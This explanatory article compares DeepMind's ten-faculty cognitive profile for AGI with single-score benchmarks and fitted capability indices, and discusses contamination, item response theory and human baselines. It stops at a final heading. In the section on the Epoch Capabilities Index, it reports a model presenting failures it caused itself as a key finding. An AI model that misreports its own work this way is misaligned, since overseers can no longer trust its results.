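# Cognitive Profiles and Single-Score Benchmarks in Google DeepMind's 2026 Framework for Measuring Progress Toward AGI

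## What the March 2026 DeepMind paper proposes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match people across the whole range of mental work, unlike a program that only plays chess or sorts photographs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, defines it in its glossary as AI that does at least as well as people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". The phrase goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a conference paper on nanotechnology and international security. For years it appeared only in technical papers, and its meaning has since shifted, as Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

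Researchers and companies have no agreed way to measure progress toward AGI. In September 2026 the chief executive of NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI both said that AGI was here. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

Six months before those claims, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measurement method in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI: A Cognitive Framework*. The paper is dated 16 March 2026. Google announced it the next day, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May. In the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) give the paper's subtitle as "A Cognitive Taxonomy". The team believes that without a framework, people make subjective claims about AGI, progress is hard to track, and responsible governance becomes more difficult.

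Their remedy borrows from psychology. They divide general intelligence into ten broad abilities, which they call cognitive faculties, and propose to test an AI system on each one and compare its results with those of ordinary adults. The outcome is a cognitive profile: ten scores, each showing where the system falls within the range of human performance. The paper contains no such profile of a real system. Its three example profiles are hypothetical. (A separate study, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), does profile real systems, on eight dimensions of its own.)

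### The complaint about existing tests

Most measurement of AI relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems and a procedure for checking the answers. Burnell and colleagues find three faults with existing benchmarks. Together, the benchmarks do not cover the breadth of human cognition. They also lack robust comparisons with people, and they are often public, which exposes them to data contamination.

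Contamination occurs when a model trains on the questions that researchers later use to test it. AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, so a public benchmark may end up in the training data even if nobody intended it. The score then reflects both recall and ability, and an outsider cannot tell how much of each.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a severe case from November 2026. The researchers tested four base models, which have been through only the first and broadest stage of training, on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. One model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, continued with other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of these appeared in its input. On a programming benchmark, it even reproduced a typo from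 the original.

The researchers then rescored all four models with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last. The correction is harsh because the model might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them. It also misses any question the model had memorised but did not write out. Still, the problem was not visible in the original averages, where ERNIE led by about five points.

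Burnell and colleagues therefore want held-out tests, whose items stay private so that no system can have trained on them. Secrecy is less effective against a developer who works out a test's format and trains a model on thousands of similar questions, a practice that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes from leaking the actual questions.

Burnell and colleagues give no overall score, but they do not argue at length against averages, and each of their ten scores is itself an aggregate. A memory score, for instance, has to combine knowledge of facts, recall of particular events and remembering to do something at the right moment. A system that was very good at the first of these and very bad at the last would get a memory score somewhere in between.

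The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published a month earlier, argues more directly against using a single number. According to its chapter on current capabilities, AI abilities vary so much between tasks and contexts that a single metric is a poor way to assess them. In the same chapter, the report notes that no taxonomy of capabilities is widely accepted, so policymakers have to work from a patchwork of benchmarks. DeepMind's list of faculties is a candidate for such a taxonomy.

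The paper names two earlier efforts, *Levels of AGI*, a 2024 scheme also from DeepMind, and *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025). Like the DeepMind paper, *A Definition of AGI* divides cognition into ten domains and finds an uneven, or jagged, profile in current models. Unlike the DeepMind paper, it gives each model one overall AGI score, with GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. It compares models with a well-educated adult, whereas the DeepMind team wants to compare them with a representative sample of the adult population.

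### The ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues drew their list of faculties from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight of the faculties are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several others.

| Faculty | What it is | Some abilities that belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information, including text | Recognising objects, understanding speech, reading code |
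| Generation | Producing outputs such as text, speech and actions | Writing grammatical sentences, using tools, controlling a computer or a robot |
| Attention | Focusing cognitive resources on particular information | Ignoring distractions, noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge, skills or behaviours through experience, study or instruction | Forming concepts, learning by watching others, learning a language |
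| Memory | Keeping track of information over time | Knowing facts, recalling events, discarding outdated information |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions through logic or inference | Deduction, induction, analogy, arithmetic |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's own cognitive processes, and monitoring and controlling them | Judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Regulating thoughts and actions in the service of goals | Planning, suppressing a habitual response, switching between tasks |
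| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions and overcoming obstacles | Spotting the pattern in a novel puzzle, designing an algorithm |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Inferring what others believe, cooperating, negotiating |

A low score on a composite faculty is harder to interpret than a low score on a basic one. According to the paper, to solve a problem a system must understand it, retrieve relevant knowledge, break the problem into sub-goals, plan a sequence of actions and carry out the plan. A failure at any of these steps could lower the problem-solving score, and a reader could not tell from that score alone which step had failed.

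Some of the boundaries between faculties are conventions. Learning means acquiring knowledge and memory means retaining it, so a system that recalls old facts but cannot take in a correction has failed at learning, while one that takes in the correction and later loses it has failed at memory. Burnell and colleagues concede that the two may be hard to tell apart in tests. The framework places working memory, the ability to manipulate information internally (for example, rotating an image in the mind), under executive functions rather than memory because it also involves attention and sometimes reasoning. Generation covers only how well a system produces an output, while reasoning and planning cover the choice of what to write or do.

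The taxonomy describes what a system can do, not how it does it. Memory is the clearest example. Psychologists who study human memory mostly look for mechanisms, such as short-term and long-term memory, but an AI system may have nothing that corresponds to them. The taxonomy therefore covers only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

Text posed a similar difficulty because people read through sight or touch, while a language model receives text directly as a series of tokens, a channel of perception that no human has. Burnell and colleagues keep text perception in the taxonomy and set the rule that an AGI should understand a given text at least as well as a person who sees it.

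The paper is not always neutral about how a system reaches its answers. It says that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning. Two systems might give identical answers to a logic test, one by inference and the other by matching each question to familiar examples. A test of results could separate them only if it included problems on which the two methods lead to different answers. The generation faculty has a comparable problem because it includes producing internal thoughts, which the paper admits may be difficult or impossible to evaluate.

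### From tests to a profile

The protocol has three stages. Researchers first run the system on a broad suite of held-out tasks that covers all ten faculties. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults, whose scores form the human baseline. Finally, they build the system's profile by finding where its performance in each faculty falls within the human distribution, for example by calculating the percentage of people it outperforms.

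Comparing a system's scores with those of the human sample shows how strong the system is by human standards. For example, a system that completes 70% of the attention tasks correctly is weak at attention if most adults complete 90%, but strong if most adults complete 50%. An ordinary benchmark without a human baseline would report only the 70%, so readers couldn't tell which was the case.

Much of this had not yet been built in March 2026. Alongside the paper, Google launched a contest on Kaggle, its data-science platform, to attract designs for some of the missing tests.

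### What lies outside the ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues treat a system's speed, tendencies, creativity, and performance in actual use as separate from its faculties. Because speed is separate, two systems could earn the same profile even if one needed a minute for each task and the other an hour, unless the tests have time limits.

A system's propensities, or what it tends to do, are easy to confuse with what it can do. The paper's list of social skills includes deception, the ability to mislead others by hiding intentions or actions, and notes that some might consider it a harmful capability. A high score on a deception test would show that a system can deceive, but not how often it does so without being asked to, which is the more urgent question for many safety purposes.

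The framework has no separate faculty for creativity, although one part of problem solving, knowledge discovery, comes close. The paper defines it as the ability to generate novel hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions.

Deployment tests start from the work that people want done. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both of which the paper cites, give AI systems the kinds of tasks that people are paid to do. Burnell and colleagues expect faculty scores to relate to performance on such work. A system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long, multi-step tasks, and one with little social understanding would probably do badly in complex dealings with people. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to demonstrate these theoretical links. For now, a poor attention score would show that a system does worse than most people on attention tests, but how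 that would affect its performance in any particular job is uncertain.

Burnell and colleagues call the taxonomy a starting point, and Burnell and Kelly hypothesize that its ten abilities are important for general intelligence. The first version does not cover touch, smell or the sense of temperature in detail, though all three could be useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing. Burnell and colleagues are also certain that AI systems will develop abilities that do not fit neatly into the ten faculties. Some AI systems can already perceive their surroundings through LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and some can generate images directly. Later versions of the taxonomy would need to include such abilities, but a sample of human adults could not provide a baseline for LiDAR perception because people lack it.

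## How a single benchmark score is made and what it hides

Most published comparisons of AI systems give each system a single score rather than a cognitive profile. That score may be the share of tasks the system got right on one benchmark, an average over several benchmarks, or a position on a scale that researchers have fitted to many benchmarks. Announcements and league tables report all three as bare numbers, though a score of 65 means something different in each case.

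### The share of tasks a system gets right

The simplest score is the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a system completed correctly. Even this depends on the choice of a scoring rule. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards blocked some prompts in outside tests. An evaluator could count each blocked prompt as a failure, or retry it on another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and score that answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators did not all use the same rule. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. On a benchmark with that rate of blocking, the choice of rule could change the same model's score by up to about eight points.

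A percentage also treats all wrong answers alike. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. Its accuracy was only four points higher than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But its hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model gives a false answer instead of admitting that it does not know, was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. Accuracy alone does not show this larger improvement, which the DeepMind taxonomy would class under metacognition.

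A benchmark can also no longer separate a good model from a better one once scores approach the maximum of 100%, which researchers call saturation. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

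### Averages over several benchmarks

Evaluators who want to cover more subjects often average the scores from several benchmarks. They multiply each score by a weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights. Equal weights are also a choice, and a subject left out of the average has a weight of zero.

GDPx, an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven domains, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the designers deliberately left out government and real estate because they want to track frontier models in the domains where those models will matter most. The article calls GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, but the model still came first on the index because its results in other domains made up for that weakness.

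An average can rise even when one of its components falls. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. (Elo ratings are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess.) The model's analysis had improved but its presentation had declined, and GPT-5.6 Sol still led all models in presentation quality.

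Averages are misleading when systems have not taken the same tests. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 40% on a hard one, for an average of 65%. A weaker model that scored 80% on the easy benchmark and skipped the hard one would have a higher average. Missing results are common in AI because developers choose which results to publish and old benchmarks drop out of use as new models master them.

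### A scale fitted to many benchmarks

A fitted scale is one way to handle missing benchmark scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores missing. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind funded this method for reducing AI capabilities to one number, and a few months later it proposed describing them with ten.

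The method gives each model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, links them:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the predicted score is 50%. The prediction rises toward 100% as capability increases above difficulty and falls toward 0% as it decreases below. The slope controls how fast the prediction changes. It is steep when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can probably do most of the others, and gentler when the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

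A computer estimates these numbers in seconds. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore anchor the scale to WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reading, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

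The paper estimates the capability of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.60. With the values above, its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) = 1 / 1.202, or 83%. The table below repeats the calculation for two later models and adds an invented benchmark that is harder and steeper.

| Model | Estimated capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande (difficulty 0, slope 1) | Predicted score on an invented benchmark (difficulty 2, slope 3) |
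|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2.65 | 93% | 88% |

The capability gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is the same in both columns, but the score gap is ten percentage points on WinoGrande and more than sixty on the invented benchmark. A ten-point gain therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard and how steep the benchmark is.

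The method can also compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them. Suppose model X scored 70% on benchmark P, and model Y scored 50% on benchmark Q. A third model took both and scored 80% on P but only 40% on Q, so Q must be harder. If both slopes are 1 and P has a difficulty of 0, the third model's capability is 1.39 and Q's difficulty is 1.79. X's capability is then 0.85 and Y's is 1.79, so Y is well ahead despite its lower percentage. The real fit uses hundreds of such overlaps at once, and Ho and colleagues drop any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

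The formula closely resembles item response theory, a statistical method psychologists use to estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of individual questions from their answers. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because answers to individual questions are often unavailable. They acknowledge that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much in the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

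### What a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it says combines 41 benchmarks. The published numbers differ from those in the paper because Epoch stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the previous high of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra.

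Going by the two calibration models, one unit of capability in the paper equals between 24 and 29 points on the index, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet one uses, so five points equal about 0.2 units. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 where GPT-6 Astra would score 50%, Claude Fable 5.2 should score about 55%. With a slope of 3, it should score about 65%. On a benchmark that both have nearly mastered, their scores would hardly differ.

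According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points when the index launched roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Epoch warns that things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

The index's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and GPT-5 scored 150, but this does not mean that Claude Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable. The index also has no maximum, so its scores are not percentages.

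Epoch compares the index to an IQ test, since both are meant to measure a broad ability that is useful for many tasks. But an IQ score is relative to other people, and the index compares models only with each other. Its calculation includes no human sample, and no point on the scale represents an average adult. The DeepMind protocol would supply the missing comparison with people.

Small differences on the index may be noise. In Epoch AI's table of past records, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an uncertainty range of 159.0 to 164.9. Claude Fable 5 then took the record with 162.5, well inside that range. Scores also change after publication, because Epoch refits the whole scale whenever new results arrive. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166, but the score Claude Fable 5.2 had to beat in November was 169.

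A high position on the index also doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards that apply to Epoch's staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues caution that this need not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and the two at the top of the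 index still fell short of the employee standard.

### What single scores do well

A single score is the better tool for some purposes, such as helping a person choosing among dozens of models to shorten the list. Ho and colleagues ranked 179 models without running any new tests. Their ranking broadly agrees with what users report. For example, it places GPT-5 above o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

Long-term trends in AI capability are hard to study without a common scale. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable, and recent models are equally hard to tell apart on WinoGrande. Ho and colleagues put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale so that they could follow progress across that whole range. They found that the capability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.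 They did not use release dates to estimate capabilities, so the steady rise was not an assumption of the method.

The result also held when Ho and colleagues removed random sets of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the scale each time. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as before. The evidence that progress accelerated is less secure. In the real data, the pace nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when the team tested its detection method on simulated data with a constant pace, the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

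The most persuasive argument for single scores is that they predict results that were not used to calculate them. Ho and colleagues used part of METR's data to relate capability to time horizon, then checked the relationship on the remaining models. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the individual benchmarks with enough data for the same check, the median was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with data from only about ten models.

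Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, took prediction further with item response theory. They collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions. From a new model's answers to 16 carefully chosen questions, their method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than seven percentage points. The method relied on other models' answers to estimate how hard those tasks were, so it could not have done this for a new benchmark. Sixteen questions would also hardly be enough to score ten faculties separately, let alone compare each score with those of a human sample.

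### Two systems with the same average

Suppose system A scores 70 out of 100 on each of DeepMind's ten faculties, while system B scores 85 on eight of them and 10 on the other two, metacognition and social cognition. Both systems average 70. B would be better at work that needs only its eight strong faculties, but it would be poor at noticing its own mistakes and understanding people. Weighting the faculties differently could break the tie, but the new average would still hide where B is weak.

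A fitted scale has the same problem. If each faculty is treated as a benchmark, and all ten have the same difficulty and a slope of 1, the fit gives A and B the same capability, about 0.85 above that difficulty, and predicts a score of 70 on every faculty. These predictions are correct for A, but for B they are 15 points too low on eight faculties and 60 points too high on the other two.

In practice, B would probably score higher. Ho and colleagues concede that their benchmarks are likely to lean toward areas such as mathematics and reasoning. An index made mostly of such tests would mainly measure the areas where B scores 85 and seldom test its two weaknesses.

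Real models are less lopsided than B, but their strengths differ. Lee calculated separate index scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and its 170 in mathematics was a record. It trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. A programmer who chose by overall score would have picked the model with weaker results on programming benchmarks.

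Ho and colleagues found similar splits where their predictions failed. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than they had predicted from its capability number, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted, while several Claude models scored lower. They read this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things.

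Ho and colleagues titled one section of their paper "AI capabilities cannot be fully described by a single number". They say they used one number anyway because it was the simplest version of an untested approach, and they wanted to see whether it would be informative. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the single number accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. They suggest a version with several dimensions as a next step. Krumdick and colleagues have since built such a model for individual questions, with one general ability that affects every question and several narrower ones. It predicted unseen results better than a model with a single ability.

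## How a cognitive profile places a system among people

Each of the ten scores in a cognitive profile is a system's rank among people, which none of the scales described so far provides. To score attention, for example, researchers would give the attention tasks to the system and the human sample, then use the same formula to combine each test-taker's results into one score. If the system scored higher than 640 out of 1,000 people, it would be at the 64th percentile for attention. The researchers would do the same for the other nine faculties.

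### From raw scores to percentiles

The last step is easiest to follow when each faculty has only one test. Suppose people average 60 out of 100 on a reasoning test, with a standard deviation of 10. (The standard deviation measures how far scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) A system that scores 75 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, at about the 93rd percentile. On an attention test, people average 92 with a standard deviation of 3. The system scores 86, which is two standard deviations below the average, at about the 2nd percentile. Compared with people, the system is weaker at attention than at reasoning, although its raw attention score is 11 points higher.

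A real faculty would need many tests, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine them. The simplest method they mention is to aggregate the results of all the tasks. Suppose the two tests above measured the same faculty, and people's scores on them had a correlation of 0.5. The system's plain average would be 80.5, compared with 76 for the average person, which would put it at about the 78th percentile. But people's scores vary more on the reasoning test, so that test affects the ranking more. Researchers could correct for this by first converting each result into standard deviations from the human average. The system's results of +1.5 and −2 would then average −0.25, which would put it at about the 39th percentile for the same answers.

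Averaging the percentiles would also be a mistake. Suppose a system is at the 90th percentile on each of four memory tasks, and people's scores on any two of the tasks have a correlation of 0.3. Few people do that well on all four, so the system's combined score would be at about the 97th percentile, not the 90th. Researchers need a combined score for each person to find the system's percentile, and published averages for the separate tasks are not enough.

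### Simple averages and item response theory

Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory could give more robust and informative faculty scores than simple aggregation. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies a common version of it to individual questions, using the same formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks. Each question has its own difficulty and its own slope, which shows how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

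In a hypothetical four-question test, every question has a difficulty of 0, but two have a slope of 2 and two have a slope of 0.5. Ana answers only the two steep questions correctly, and Ben only the two shallow ones. A simple average gives each 50%. The formula's best-fitting abilities are 0.86 for Ana and −0.86 for Ben, because success on a steep question is stronger evidence of ability. When everyone answers the same questions, this version of the formula weights each correct answer by the question's slope, so a hard question counts for more than an easy one only if it also separates test-takers better.

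The choice of method affects real rankings. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted a related formula, which also allows for lucky guesses, to the answers of more than 3,000 language models. Two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande received ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate had done better on the harder questions, which in this case also separated models more sharply. Ranking by ability instead of accuracy moved between 23% and 31% of the models more than ten places. Ten places is a small move in such a large field, and the two measures correlated at 0.96 or higher on the benchmarks where the team made this comparison.

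Tests of related subjects provide better evidence for the method. Li and colleagues ranked models on college chemistry and on high-school chemistry. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.44 when models were ranked by accuracy and 0.90 when they were ranked by estimated ability. The ability estimates seem to have captured more of what the two tests had in common.

Item response theory could also make it easier to collect human scores. Few volunteers would complete every task for ten faculties, but the method can place people on one scale even if they answered different questions. On HellaSwag, a benchmark with 5,600 questions, Li and colleagues needed an average of 41 questions per model. Their ability estimates differed by an average of 0.157 from those based on the full set, on a scale where most models fall between −3 and 3.

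A cognitive profile, however, would need the same difficulties and slopes to describe both people and AI systems. These values may not even transfer from one language to another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines language models' answers to translated versions of the same mathematics questions and reports that the slopes had an average correlation of only about 0.10 between languages. A question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore do so poorly in Japanese.

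Standard versions of the method also assume that a more able test-taker has a better chance on every question. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) drops this assumption because models differ in which questions suit them. People and models may differ from each other even more in this way. For *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) built a vocabulary test meant to get harder as the words became rarer, but the models did about as well on rare words as on common ones. If people found the rare words much harder, a single difficulty value per word for both people and models would be misleading.

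### What percentiles hide

Percentiles are easy to understand, but they compress differences at both ends of the human range. The table shows this for the reasoning test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Score | Standard deviations above the average | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 50th |
| 70 | 1 | 84th |
| 75 | 1.5 | 93rd |
| 84 | 2.4 | 99.2nd |
| 100 | 4 | 99.997th |

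Raising a score from 60 to 70 moves a system up 34 percentile points, while raising it from 84 to 100 moves it up less than one. A profile in whole percentiles would show a system scoring 84 at the same height as one with a perfect score. Scores of 20 and 36 are both below the 1st percentile, so a weak system could improve a lot without any visible change in its profile.

Galatzer-Levy, who also worked on the DeepMind framework, and colleagues found this problem in real systems. They adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test with published human norms, and gave them to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several models reached the maximum score of 150 on working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which includes visual puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 10th percentile and every other model scored below the 1st. All six models are old, so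 these percentiles are a poor guide to current systems, but the results show that a single profile can reach both the top and the bottom of a human scale.

The team then built harder tests to track progress. The longest sequences to remember have nine items on the Wechsler test and 1,600 on the new tests. The researchers compared the results with those of other models instead of people. This let them measure improvement far beyond the human range, but it removed the human reference point that a cognitive profile is supposed to provide.

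A system can outperform everyone in the sample. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 predicted a group's average judgments more accurately than any of the 555 participants, which put it at the "100th percentile". If the participants were a random sample, up to about one in 190 people in the wider population could still do better, at 95% confidence. When the researchers restricted the model to the whole-number ratings that people had used, two participants beat it.

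An alternative to percentiles is a scale that keeps rising as fewer people succeed. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels based on the share of the world's population that could answer a question. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. On a percentile scale, everything above level 2 falls within the top 1%. But few samples include enough people to measure such rare abilities directly.

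### How many people a baseline needs

A system's percentile is also uncertain because it is estimated from a sample of people. If a share p of the population scores below the system, and researchers test n randomly chosen people, the standard error of their estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples give a result within two standard errors of the true value. For a system at the 50th percentile, two standard errors is about ten percentage points with 100 people and three with 1,000. At the 93rd percentile, it is about five points with 100 people and 1.6 with 1,000.

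A sample of 100 people provides little information about the top of the scale. If a system is truly at the 99th percentile, such samples will contain an average of one person who beats it, and 37% of them will contain nobody who does. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain about ten. Voncken, Albers and Timmerman (2018), in *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores*, cite earlier research that found confidence intervals for extreme percentiles unreliable with fewer than 1,000 people. They also note that publishers of psychological tests often report the error in an individual's score but ignore the error in the norms.

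These margins assume that the researchers choose people at random from the right population. If they don't, testing more people will not correct the baseline.

### Whose performance counts as human

Burnell and colleagues would limit their representative sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school degree. They want to sample widely, but they also want to know how a system would handle real-world situations, which require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, often with the help of formal education. Participants would receive the same instructions and worked examples as the system, answer in the same format and have access to the same tools.

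The proposal excludes children and adults who did not finish high school. It also does not specify which population the sample should represent. A sample of Americans would differ from a sample of the world's high-school graduates in language, age and schooling, so a system's profile could depend on which sample is used.

Suppose scores on the reasoning test average 50 among adults who did not finish upper secondary school, 60 among those who did, and 70 among graduate students, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A system that scores 65 is at the 69th percentile of the adults who finished upper secondary school. If adults who did not finish made up 30% of the baseline, the system would rise to about the 76th percentile. If the baseline included only graduate students, it would fall to the 31st percentile, below the human median.

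Some human baselines are made up of graduate students. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often compare systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as students, collaborators or crowd workers. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recorded one in 146 cases and none in 305.

Recent tests of social understanding show why a human average is not enough for a profile. The human score in *AffToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about emotions in group interactions, comes from five graduate students. Each answered a separate set of 50 questions, and together they got 88.8% right. Their individual scores are therefore not directly comparable and do not provide a distribution in which to place a system.

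In *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, five people answered the same 300 questions and got between 253 and 260 right. A system that got 252 right would rank below all five people, and nine more correct answers, or three percentage points, would place it above them all.

Larger samples can still be narrow. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which tests cognitive capabilities of language models, has a baseline of 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. The average age in the oldest group is 27.6. The high-school students would not qualify for the DeepMind baseline, and the other two groups are far from representative of the adults who would qualify. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, describes its 30 adults as a convenience sample, meant to check that people can understand the tasks rather than to estimate the population's ability.

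The ARC Prize Foundation came closer to testing ordinary people for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that people can solve all the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can solve each one.

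The foundation's reference score is also higher than a typical person's. For each level, the foundation ranks only the participants who completed it, by the number of actions they needed, and takes a result near the middle. It also excluded participants who rushed through games with little effort, which is reasonable when measuring ability but probably raises the reference score further. A percentile as DeepMind defines it would include everyone who made a serious attempt.

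Matching human performance can mean different things even within one paper. *VISTA* (2026) evaluates an AI system on three sets of visual tasks. One is ARC-AGI-3, which uses the human reference score just described. Another uses the median score of the people who played each game, from a pool of 106 online participants. The third uses the average accuracy of 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

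Tools can also change the human baseline. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) could use an AI coding assistant, so their scores reflect people working with AI.

Romero and colleagues try to correct for narrow samples without testing more people. They give a language model a question, a description of the sample and the share of the sample that answered correctly, then ask it to predict the share in a different population. The model has to account for age, schooling, health, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

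The researchers checked the method by having models predict the results of a full sample from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by three to four percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the uncorrected subgroup results, so the correction seems to have made the estimates worse. Romero and colleagues also found that errors grew with cultural distance, and they warn that the models have Western biases. For now, the method is a poor substitute for recruiting the people a baseline is supposed to represent.

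### Three sources of uncertainty

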